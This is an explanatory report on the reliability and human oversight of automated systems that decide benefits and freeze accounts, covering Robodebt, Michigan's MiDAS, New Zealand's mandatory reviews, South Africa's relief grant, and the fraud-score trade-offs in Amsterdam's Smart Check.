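# Reliability and oversight of limited AI systems that control public services or financial accounts

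## What these systems do and where their limits lie

Governments, utilities and banks use software to decide who receives a benefit, which account to freeze, which payment to send and when a pump starts or a traffic signal changes. Some of this software only advises an official or a clerk, while some acts by itself and can often take less into account than the person who used to do the work. Reliability here means how often such a system goes wrong and in what way. Oversight means how people limit the system, check it, stop it and repair the damage.

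### One payment, from payslip to appeal

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes. As *Universal Credit and automated decision making* describes, the government automated the core work of determining eligibility, assessing entitlement, calculating payments and detecting fraud, which human decision makers used to do.

Employers report each wage to the tax office, HMRC, on or before payday. HMRC passes the figure to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), whose software adds up the claimant's earnings in each monthly "assessment period" and adjusts the benefit accordingly. According to DWP's staff guide *Real Time Information*, the data leaves out self-employed income and the wages of some very low earners and of people whose employers are exempt from online filing, so claimants must report these earnings themselves.

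A worker might earn £1,200 a month, with payday on the 30th and an assessment period that runs from the 30th to the 29th. One year 30 May falls on a Sunday, so the employer pays on Friday the 28th and reports that date. The software then counts both the April and May wages, £2,400, in one period and nothing in the next, although the worker's income has not changed. A clerk with both payslips could have judged which month each wage belonged to, but the automatic calculation left out that step.

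The privacy group medConfidential objected to this in *HMRC-DWP 'Real Time Information' income sharing* (2020), pointing out that HMRC already knew how often each person got paid and that the clashes were "predictable from a calendar". The claimant still carried the burden, and could lose the award and have to reapply. The rules now allow a wage to be moved to another period when a monthly-paid claimant has two paydays in one, as Revenuebenefits' *RTI and Universal Credit* sets out.

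When the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) notifies a claimant of a decision that can be appealed, the law requires it to mention the right to appeal and the right to a written statement of reasons, as *You reap what you code* (2023), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), explains. Since 2013, claimants have had to ask DWP to reconsider the decision before they can appeal, provided that the notice told them so. This stage is called mandatory reconsideration. But when an award changes because the earnings feed changed, the change does not legally count as a decision, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE. To reverse a reduction that the software made in one step, a claimant may therefore have to obtain a decision, ask for reconsideration and then appeal. CPAG adds that the online journal, where claimants write to DWP, has no function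 for marking a message as a request to revise an award.

### Control and advice

Here, a system has control if it can make a decision take effect without a person approving it first. The earnings calculation has control, while a program that only puts a warning beside a claim gives advice.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which makes it easier to tell whether a system has control. "This claimant has probably under-reported her earnings" is a prediction. "Suspend her payment" is a recommendation. A person or a system then decides to suspend the payment, and the decision is executed when the payment run goes out without her name. Software has control when it can reach execution without a person's approval. A system that suspends a payment on Friday unless an officer objects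 by Thursday therefore has control too, because no one has to approve the suspension.

A system that only advises staff controls decisions in practice when staff approve nearly everything it recommends, right or wrong. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that this is happening, because staff should approve most of a good system's recommendations. Suppose software recommends stopping 1,000 benefits and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. Perfect reviewers would approve 950. Reviewers who approve 998 have caught at most two of the 50 errors, so at least 48 claimants wrongly lose their benefits, as they would have without any review. A better measure is the share of wrong recommendations that staff override, meaning reverse or stop. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, lowers that share, as does a heavy caseload. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance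 in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six algorithmic systems in state and county welfare, partly using data on how often staff override recommendations.

In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) makes a broader criticism. He argues that the reviewer often gets involved only after others have set the system's objective, its data and the trade-offs between its goals, so review addresses effects but not their causes. This is persuasive for a system that runs a whole city's services, Santoro's main, hypothetical example. It is less persuasive for a single benefit claim, where an officer can still prevent the harm by telephoning the claimant before signing.

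### Four kinds of system

The simplest systems apply fixed rules that people wrote in advance. The Universal Credit calculation, for example, reduces a payment by an amount the rules specify if earnings in the period go above a set threshold. Many people would not call this AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* notes that if-then programs dominated AI research for decades and still run in office software, but that some experts would no longer call them AI.

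This report covers systems that follow fixed rules, whether or not they are called AI. Fixed rules can stop a payment with no clerk involved, and a rule was enough to produce Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised false debts against benefit recipients. Newer systems also tend to apply a fixed rule as their last step. For example, a score of 0.87 has no effect until somebody decides that any score above 0.85 blocks the payment.

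A risk score is a numerical estimate, based on past cases, of how likely a person or payment is to be fraudulent or wrong. A bank might score every outgoing transfer and hold those with the highest scores. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses the same technique in child welfare, where a model combines administrative records into a score that supports the screening of cases.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. To pay a bill, for example, it might read the invoice, look up the supplier, check the balance and submit the transfer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects agents to change how customers deal with their banks, according to Banking Dive's account of the FCA's June 2026 Mills Review.

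Automatic controllers repeatedly read sensors and adjust equipment. Santoro notes that Los Angeles and New York use AI to retime traffic signals as conditions change. Nobody could approve each light change individually.

### Where the limits lie

In this report, a limited AI system is software that can take in or weigh fewer considerations than the person who did the job before, however skilled it is at other tasks. A program that plays chess superbly may still be limited as a benefits officer. Four different things can limit a system in this way, and they call for different remedies.

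The most familiar limit is missing information. The earnings feed contains no self-employed income, and in 2020 the calculation did not use the pay frequency that HMRC held. In other services, the missing information is harder to list. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with hundreds of American child protection workers, starts from the observation that people may have information the algorithm lacks. For example, a social worker who has read a caller's account of a child may know something the database does not record.

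Software relies on measurable quantities, which are usually proxies for what the agency wants. For example, wages by date of payment stand in for what a household had to live on that month. A fraud score built from past investigations predicts whom investigators caught, which is not the same as who cheated. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* classifies systems by whether their budget justifications and public reports mainly measure money saved and violations detected, or people reached and harm prevented. A system built for savings can meet its target by refusing valid claims. A caseworker can also pursue aims that the formula leaves out, and *Better Together?* gives equity as an example.

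A limited system may also have no way to recognise an unusual case. The Universal Credit software accepts earnings of £2,400 as valid. A person would wonder why the wage had doubled, but the software checks for this only if someone has built in a rule, such as one that holds any award when reported earnings double in a month. This is a serious problem for oversight because many safeguards rely on escalation, in which the system passes a case to a person. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, on a 2024 survey by the Bank of England, describes semi-autonomous models that decide alone except where "critical or ambiguous decisions" call for human oversight. If the model has to identify the ambiguous cases itself, it will not pass on the ones it fails to recognise.

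The last limit is that these systems have no authority to make exceptions, as an Australian case shows. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers who miss required tasks collect demerits and can end up in a "penalty zone". There, the first failure costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third cancels the benefit, after which the person must wait four weeks and reapply. The law originally said that the decision maker "must" impose the penalty unless the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. In April 2022 Parliament made the penalty discretionary, so someone had to consider the job seeker's circumstances before cancelling the benefit. The computer system kept cancelling benefits automatically. By the time the responsible department, DEWR, paused these cancellations in July 2024, 964 people had lost their income support this way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation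 in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found the cancellations unlawful. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) announced money for safeguards and targeted compensation.

More intelligent software could have spared those 964 people only if it also had permission to do so. A leading language model of late 2026 could read a long case file, notice that a wage had arrived early because of a weekend, and draft a clear letter about it. Many of the systems that agencies and banks run are far simpler, and some are no more than if-then rules. A stronger model would be much better at recognizing unusual cases. It would also help with missing information when the facts are in documents it may open, but not when, for example, nobody has sent the payslip. It would not correct the system's goal while the agency still rewarded the wrong thing. Its power to make exceptions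 would still depend on the law and on the permissions the agency grants.

### Where people stand

People can oversee such a system in three ways. They can approve each decision before it takes effect, as when an officer signs every suspension. They can monitor the system while it acts and step in when something looks wrong, as an operator does in a waterworks control room. Or they can set its goals and review the overall results afterwards, as when traffic engineers choose how to weigh a bus full of passengers against a line of cars, then look at the month's delays. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't distinguish between these, and Santoro observes that people presume humans remain responsible whenever anyone reviews the system's outputs or can override it.

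The system lacks control only when a person must approve each action beforehand, and this takes a lot of staff time. An officer with 400 files to clear in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 67 seconds for each, barely enough to open the attachments. Monitoring takes less staff time, but it works only if staff can detect a problem in time to act on it. A review of totals can reveal patterns that no single file shows, such as one district losing benefits at twice the rate of its neighbours. It would miss an error affecting a worker who was paid early, because the worker's earnings over the two periods add up correctly. Many organisations combine these approaches, letting software handle small or routine actions and requiring approval for the rest.

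### Why agencies and banks automate, and how far they have gone

Of the reasons to use these systems, speed is the easiest to document. Brazil's Alice system scans public purchasing for signs of fraud and error. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits, and it helped cut audit processing from 400 days to 8, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). The UK government likewise hopes for faster service and better fraud detection in its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

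Saving money is nearly as strong a motive for adopting these systems. In a global survey of the financial industry, 73% of firms named operational efficiency as a benefit they expect by 2030, more than named any other (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*). Governments under fiscal pressure also adopt AI to save money, but on limited evidence. Half of OECD countries told the OECD they use evidence of potential efficiency or savings when they adopt AI, yet only 10 of 36 reported measuring the impact of any use.

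Software also applies a fixed rule consistently, so two offices using it reach the same answer on the same facts, whereas two clerks may not. However, a mistake in the rule affects everyone it covers. An agency with more claims than its caseworkers can handle may see little alternative to automation, at least for routine claims.

In the OECD's 2025 survey, which did not include Germany or the United States, 35 of 36 member countries used AI in at least one area of government. The share using it in public services rose from 67% in 2023 to 75%, and in internal processes from 70% to 86%. A country counts if it has a single use, so these figures show how widely AI has spread but indicate little about how much it controls. American federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number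 of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Some of that growth probably reflects better record-keeping. FedScoop also points to NASA, whose entries rose more than twentyfold to 425. AI inventories are likely to miss many fixed-rule systems, since agencies may not regard them as AI.

For banking, the best current source is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey on the subject with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The more detailed questions went to 105 firms, which reported the following about agents:

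| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Any agents deployed | 80% |
| Support for human decisions | 80% |
| Actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Human approval required for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy, with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The bottom row amounts to about two firms, but by the definition used here nearly half of the firms have handed over some control, because an agent that acts within predefined rules has control inside those rules. It is hard to tell how much control they have handed over, since the most common agents do office work and coding, where an action may be as small as filing a document. No more than 9% of the firms use agents, or plan to within a year, for any one sensitive task such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Worldwide figures are similar. In *An eye on AI in financial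 services*, a summary of the Cambridge survey, the law firm Burges Salmon reports that about 21% of financial firms are beyond the pilot stage with agents, and suspects that most of them are young technology companies. All of these figures cover only agents, not the risk scores and fixed rules that banks use to hold payments and freeze accounts.

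## Fixed rules that stop payments or raise false debts

Computers that apply fixed rules seldom make arithmetic errors. When such a system takes money from people who owe nothing, the cause is usually a faulty rule that the program applied as designed.

Ministers set the aim of a benefit rule, drafters write the statute, analysts turn the statute into a specification, and programmers turn the specification into code, which runs on whatever data the agency can get. Any of these steps can produce a rule that misstates the law. In the Australian job-seeker penalties, for example, the software kept cancelling benefits after Parliament had made cancellation discretionary. A rule can also rely on data collected for another purpose, as Universal Credit does with payroll reports, or omit an exception that everybody involved took for granted. Ordinary software tests tend to miss these problems because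 testers check the program against its specification, and the program matches it.

### Robodebt

Australia's benefit agency, Centrelink, calculates unemployment and student payments from what a person earned each fortnight, while the tax office holds a figure for the year. From 2004 Centrelink routinely compared the two sets of records and found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest, asking questions about the mismatch before deciding whether the person owed anything.

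The government wanted to pursue the rest as well. Its 2015 budget projected A$1.5 billion in recoveries from a new scheme, which the press later named Robodebt. In July 2016 an online system began to replace the manual work. It prompted people to confirm or correct their income for past years. If they did not supply fortnightly figures, the software spread the annual tax figure evenly over 26 fortnights, recalculated the benefit for each one and raised a debt for the difference. The system could send 20,000 notices a week, as many as the cases staff had previously investigated in a year.

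A simplified example shows the error. A woman earns A$20,000 in ten fortnights of work, then loses her job and claims benefit for the year's other 16 fortnights, when she earns nothing. She reports this correctly and receives the full payment. Suppose the rules let her earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit and cut the payment by 50 cents for every dollar above that.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
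|---|---|---|
| Average income | A$20,000 ÷ 26 | A$769 a fortnight |
| Income above the allowance | A$769 − A$150 | A$619 a fortnight |
| Supposed overpayment | 50% of A$619 | about A$309.60 a fortnight |
| Debt over 16 fortnights on benefit | 16 × A$309.60 | about A$4,950 |

She owes nothing. The software moved wages from the months when she worked into months when she didn't, then charged her for failing to report them.

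Averaging gives the right answer for some people. If a person claimed all year and earned the same amount every fortnight, the average matches what they earned each fortnight. It also works if earnings varied but always stayed above the allowance and below the level at which the payment stops, because within that range each extra dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents in any fortnight. But people mostly claim unemployment benefit because their income has stopped, and many leave it when their income starts again, so the method was least accurate for the people the agency applied it to.

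The averaged figure stood unless the recipient disproved it. Some of the debts were older than the records the tax office asks people to keep, and the notices did not explain how Centrelink had calculated the sum. Under the old system, an officer had to establish the overpayment before raising a debt.

Officials had been warned that this might be unlawful. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department a draft opinion against the practice, which the department never had finalised. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* (Schneider, 2023) reports that the later public inquiry described a scheme that people knew from its inception to be inconsistent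 with social security law. The scheme ended because of a court case that Victoria Legal Aid brought for one recipient, Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government agreed to Federal Court orders that her averaged debt was unlawful, and in May 2020 it announced it would scrap the scheme and repay 470,000 debts.

Published totals differ because they measure different things. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. Not all of them paid, and The New Daily (2023) reports that more than A$750 million was taken from 381,000 people. A later government spoke of more than 500,000 victims. The scheme saved little money even before the refunds. By September 2019 it had cost A$606 million and recovered A$785 million. The state then had to repay nearly all the money it had recovered.

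A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 with 57 recommendations. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, she wrote that she had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy. But she was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public, including how little interest anyone had taken in whether it was legal. She also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that he had relied on his department's advice.

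Several people noticed the flaw in averaging, which anyone could see by comparing a year's income with a fortnightly benefit. Either none of them could stop the notices, or those who could chose not to.

### Michigan: from mismatch to fraud

Michigan had already used a similar system with harsher results, because it produced fraud accusations as well as debts. The state's unemployment agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and it could spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. Someone who earned US$6,000 in the first six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven would appear to have hidden about US$460 a week in wages.

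When the figures disagreed, the software sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account, asking among other things whether the person had intentionally given false information. Many had stopped claiming long before and no longer opened the account. If the person did not answer within ten days, the software could record fraud without any staff looking at the file.

Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch nor an unopened message is evidence of intent. An employer may have entered the wrong dates, or a claimant may have misread the form. The agency still demanded the benefit back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds. For an alleged overpayment of US$3,000, a fourfold penalty raised the total demanded to US$15,000 before interest.

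The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the findings that the software had made alone and concluded that 93% were wrong. It also reversed close to half of the findings that involved staff. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues write in *Governing with AI* that nearly 40,000 people were falsely accused, and they attribute the accusations to AI. Calling the system AI can mislead, because the decisive step was a fixed rule that treated people who did not respond as guilty. Anyone who read the specification could have objected to that rule without knowing anything about AI.

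### New Zealand's suspended payments

In Australia and Michigan, one bad rule in each place caused most of the harm. The wrongful suspensions in New Zealand in 2026 had several causes, which critics of the government tended to treat as one.

The Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025, in force from 2 March 2026, requires the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) to check certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks. About 330,000 people a year must confirm their circumstances. MSD suspends assistance for those who do not respond in time or who leave out required information. New Zealand Legislation's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* states that automated decision-making would administer parts of the reviews. This is to reduce the impact on frontline staff, according to a disclosure statement from the Parliamentary Counsel Office.

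The largest group of errors came from the law. Pensioners and veterans receive a Winter Energy Payment to help with heating. Nobody intended a missed review of another benefit to stop this payment, but the Act contained no clause to prevent it. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports that 16,270 people had their winter payments affected, with arrears of up to NZ$301.06. Software and staff both applied the Act as Parliament had passed it, so even a perfect translation of the statute into code would have produced the same suspensions.

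The second group of suspensions happened because MSD had too few staff for the work. It had expected about a third of those who replied to report a change of circumstances, but around 80% did, so each form took longer to process. Fewer people than expected used the online form, too. Paperwork piled up until mid-August, and people who had done everything right lost payments because MSD had not finished processing their replies. The backlog led to suspensions for 2,460 people on a main benefit, with average arrears of NZ$390, and for 11,990 people on supplementary help such as housing support, with average arrears of NZ$140. These suspensions equal roughly a tenth of the 137,000 reviews that MSD had carried out by then, although some people had their payments restored before the next one was due.

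MSD attributes the backlog to poor forecasting. In *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), the Public Service Association blames the loss of more than 700 jobs, almost 10% of the ministry's workforce. Both can be true, because the forecast was badly wrong and a larger staff would have been better able to cope with the mistake.

The software itself played a smaller part. A fault stopped the emails alerting people to new correspondence, which added to the workload. According to the union, automatic suspension warnings did go out, prompting still more people to contact staff who were already behind. *What's going on at the MSD?* (Oliver, 2026) reports that MSD admitted it had not fully processed some responses "before their expiry date". In effect, a form waiting in the ministry's queue was treated as if it had never arrived. Pausing the deadline when a form was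 received would have protected these people however long the queue grew.

The official case for automation did not account for this effect on workload. The Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* gives triggering reviews as an example of a routine task that software can take over to free up staff time. Sending a review form takes almost no staff time, but every form returned with a change needs an assessment. Automating the forms but not the assessments can therefore increase staff workload, and the suspension date arrives even if the assessments are not finished.

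Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* (2026) reports that a staff member raised the winter payment problem on 30 April, two days after the payments began, but senior leaders did not learn of the full issue until 13 August, 15 weeks later. NEWS WIRE's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an AI-written article that quotes the ministry's review, explains that staff and clients who asked about the suspensions were told that the system was following the law. The review accepts that this answer was "technically correct". The people answering had checked the software against the statute and found no fault, but nobody in a position to act asked whether the statute matched its purpose.

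In late May, Parliament widened MSD's powers to automate by passing a further law under urgency. It lets the ministry approve an automated system to make any decision under specified provisions, with safeguards. The ministry said this would not involve generative AI, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). That assurance did not address the problem that was stopping pensioners' heating payments at the time.

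### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 a month, in May 2020 for people with almost no other support. The April 2022 regulations required people to apply online, and software checked each applicant's bank account and government databases for signs of income or another grant. In many cases the regulations treated the result as final, according to legal scholar Mark Gaffley's explanation of the litigation, *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026).

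One test was whether money had come into the applicant's account. A deposit might be a loan from a neighbour, or cash the applicant was holding for a relative without a bank account, and bank records seldom show why one person sent money to another. Poor households often share money in this way, so deposits are an especially bad proxy for income among the people the grant is meant for.

Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated the target group at 18.3 million. The 2022 regulations also tightened the income limit, so the drop does not measure the software's errors. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups that brought the case, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, told the appeal court that the databases wrongly excluded people at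 a rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed. Both figures come from one side of the case. A 99% failure rate would be unremarkable if nearly all the first decisions were correct, but it is very hard to defend if around a third were wrong.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It held that the online-only process infringed the rights to equality and social security. The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, and to raise both the grant and the income threshold over time in line with the cost of living. Gaffley interprets the judgment as allowing automated decisions in principle, provided the state monitors whether they meet constitutional requirements.

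Besides finding mistakes, Judge Leonard Twala held that the design had an "ulterior purpose" to exclude people, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*. If he is right, the vetting was a way to ration a limited budget, and a more accurate income test would have defeated that aim. The government's defence also rests largely on cost. The Treasury told the Supreme Court of Appeal that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, as Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa*. That argument concerns how many people the state can afford to help, and it does little to justify refusing an eligible person because of a deposit of borrowed money.

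The appeal judges heard the case on 25 August 2026 and asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. They had not ruled by 25 November. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that about 8 million people were receiving the grant at that time, and that the government had put the policy meant to replace it on hold until the judgment.

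### What a caseworker would have noticed

Whether a person should have made the decisions in these cases depends on what that person could look into and was allowed to do.

| Fault | A competent caseworker free to investigate | A caseworker bound by the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: a year's income spread over 26 fortnights | Would see from payslips that the work had stopped | Would raise the same false debt |
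| Michigan: an unanswered questionnaire treated as fraud | Would telephone the claimant or the employer | Would record the same fraud |
| New Zealand: no protection for the winter payment | Would query it, as one did within two days | Would have to suspend the payment |
| New Zealand: replies stuck in a queue | Would look for the reply before suspending | Would do the same, given enough time |
| South Africa: a deposit treated as income | Would ask where the money came from | Would refuse the grant |
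| South Africa: online applications only | Would help someone who came to an office | Would never meet that person |

Some evidence supports the right-hand column. Robodebt's first year, from July 2015, was largely manual, and officers used averaging too. In Michigan, findings that involved staff were wrong much less often than fully automated ones, but their error rate was still near one half, which is far too high for accusations of fraud. Only the New Zealand backlog clearly needed more staff under the existing rule. In the other cases, staff would have needed permission to depart from the rule, or someone above them would have had to change it.

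A caseworker can repeat the same error, but only slowly. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, Centrelink would have needed two decades to reach the 400,000 people whom Robodebt charged in less than five years. That would have left time for complaints and court cases to challenge the error. This safeguard is expensive, however, and it also delays correct payments.

Régis and colleagues warn that governments which encode old rules and fragmented procedures in new systems will intensify the faults they already have. South Africa's reliance on ill-suited records fits this warning, but Robodebt was worse in one respect. Its designers removed a sound step from the older procedure, the officer's investigation, because it slowed the work. An analyst writing a specification can see a telephone call to an employer as mere delay, even when it is the only way anyone finds out whether the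 debt exists.

Errors caused by fixed rules have one advantage, which is that everyone harmed shares an identifiable feature. Once the Australian government conceded that averaging was unlawful, it could look for the debts based on averaging. MSD had a count of affected winter payments in August, and its review later added about 1,400 people. But the ministry had to go through 51,000 client files one at a time to find the people its overloaded staff had failed.

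## Risk scores that flag people and freeze accounts

Errors in a risk score are harder to trace than errors in a fixed rule, because the score combines many weak clues and the people it wrongly flags may have little in common. Some wrong flags are also unavoidable, and where fraud is rare, even a good model often flags more honest people than fraudsters.

### How a score leads to a frozen account

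Developers start with past cases labelled, for example, "fraud" or "no fraud", usually after an investigation. For each case they collect facts that staff knew before the case was labelled, such as the size of a payment or the number of addresses on file. A learning program finds the combination of facts that best separates the two groups. The resulting model gives each new case a score, often between 0 and 1. Managers then choose a threshold and decide what happens to cases above it. A benefits agency might ask for documents or open an investigation. A bank might text the customer, hold the payment, or freeze or close the account.

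Three ratios describe how well the model detects fraud. In the formulas, TP (true positives) is the number of fraudulent cases the model flags, and FN (false negatives) is the number it misses. FP (false positives) is the number of honest cases it flags, and TN (true negatives) is the number it doesn't flag.

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of fraudulent cases that the model flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of honest cases that it flags.
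- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right.

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 500 (0.5%) are fraudulent. Its model flags 450 (90%) of the fraudulent payments and 1,990 (2%) of the 99,500 legitimate ones. Of the 2,440 alerts that staff receive, only 18% are correct (the model's precision), even though the model wrongly flags so few legitimate payments.

Precision is low because the base rate, the share of payments that are fraudulent, is only 0.5%. With base rate b, sensitivity s and false positive rate f, precision equals sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). If 5% of payments were fraudulent, the same model would have a precision of 70%. The bank's model classifies 98% of payments correctly despite its low precision, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% correctly.

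### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and lets more fraud through. The table continues the example with invented but plausible figures.

| Threshold | Frauds caught, of 500 | Legitimate payments flagged | Alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 485 | 5,970 | 6,455 | 7.5% |
| Middle | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 | 18% |
| High | 350 | 398 | 748 | 47% |
| Very high | 200 | 50 | 250 | 80% |

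As the threshold is lowered, more legitimate payments are flagged for each additional fraud caught. Lowering it from high to middle catches 100 more frauds and flags 1,592 more legitimate payments, about 16 per additional fraud. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 35 more frauds and flags another 3,980 legitimate payments, about 114 per additional fraud.

The right threshold depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Let L be the loss that holding a payment prevents if it is fraudulent, C the harm the hold does if the payment is legitimate, and p the probability of fraud. A hold is worthwhile when p × L > (1 − p) × C, that is, when p > C / (C + L). If the potential loss is £1,000 and a delay costs an honest customer £50, the bank should hold any payment with a fraud probability above about 5%. If it freezes the whole account instead, and the customer suffers £500 of harm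 through missed rent and bank charges, the threshold rises to about 33%. It therefore makes little sense to use the same threshold for texting a customer, holding a payment and freezing an account.

### What accuracy on past data hides

Developers normally test a model on past cases held out of its training. This shows whether the model can reproduce old results, but three problems can go undetected.

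The first problem is selective labels. An agency knows whether a claim was wrong only if somebody checked it. If investigators never checked self-employed plumbers with tidy paperwork, the records contain no examples of dishonest ones, and the model learns nothing about them. The test cases have the same gap, so the model can score very well while missing a whole type of fraud.

The model then starts to influence its own training data. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claimants, and 5% of the claims in both are fraudulent. Investigators check 800 people in the first district and 200 in the second, and find 40 and 10 frauds. If developers treat everyone else as honest, the first district appears to have four times as much fraud. The next model flags more people there, so investigators check more of them and find more fraud. Training only on people who were investigated weakens this loop,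 since 5% of checks find fraud in both districts, but it brings back the problem of selective labels. Checking some cases at random, whatever their score, helps with both problems, but it means investigating people whom nobody suspects.

The third problem is drift, a fall in accuracy that occurs when people, rules or data change. A test on last year's cases cannot detect drift caused by this year's changes. For example, fraudsters switch methods once banks start to block the old ones, and a new benefit rule can bring in claimants unlike any in the training data.

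### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few agencies have tried as hard as Amsterdam to build a fair risk score, or disclosed as much about the result. The city's Smart Check model screened welfare applications for signs of serious errors. Caseworkers already screened applications and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

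Smart Check used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how much each input adds to a score. Its 15 inputs included past benefits, total assets and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 earlier investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56. By this report's definitions, it gave advice and did not have control. The register entry, City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, describes one employee who checked each flag, another who investigated, and a third who decided on the benefit.

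Before using the model on live claims, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
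|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the last. No adjustment could have made the groups equal on all four, because the share of applications worth investigating differed between them. For example, a model might flag 80% of applications with errors and 10% of those without, in two groups of 1,000 where 10% of the first group's applications and 20% of the second's contain errors. It would make 80 correct and 90 wrong flags in the first group, and 160 correct and 80 wrong in the second. People whose applications have no errors would face the same risk of being flagged in both groups, but 47% of flags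 would be correct in the first group and 67% in the second. The conflict would disappear only if the model were perfect or both groups had the same share of applications with errors.

The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted needless investigations to fall equally on each group. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as Westerners, and men 14% more likely than women. The nationality gaps appeared even though the city had left nationality out of the inputs.

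Developers then reweighted the training data so that some cases counted more than others. They gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among applications worth investigating, and did the opposite among the rest. This weakened the link the model had learned between migrants' traits and faulty applications. The gap by nationality nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and childless applicants, which the city had not examined, had widened.

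The live pilot in mid-2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and its flags were no more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

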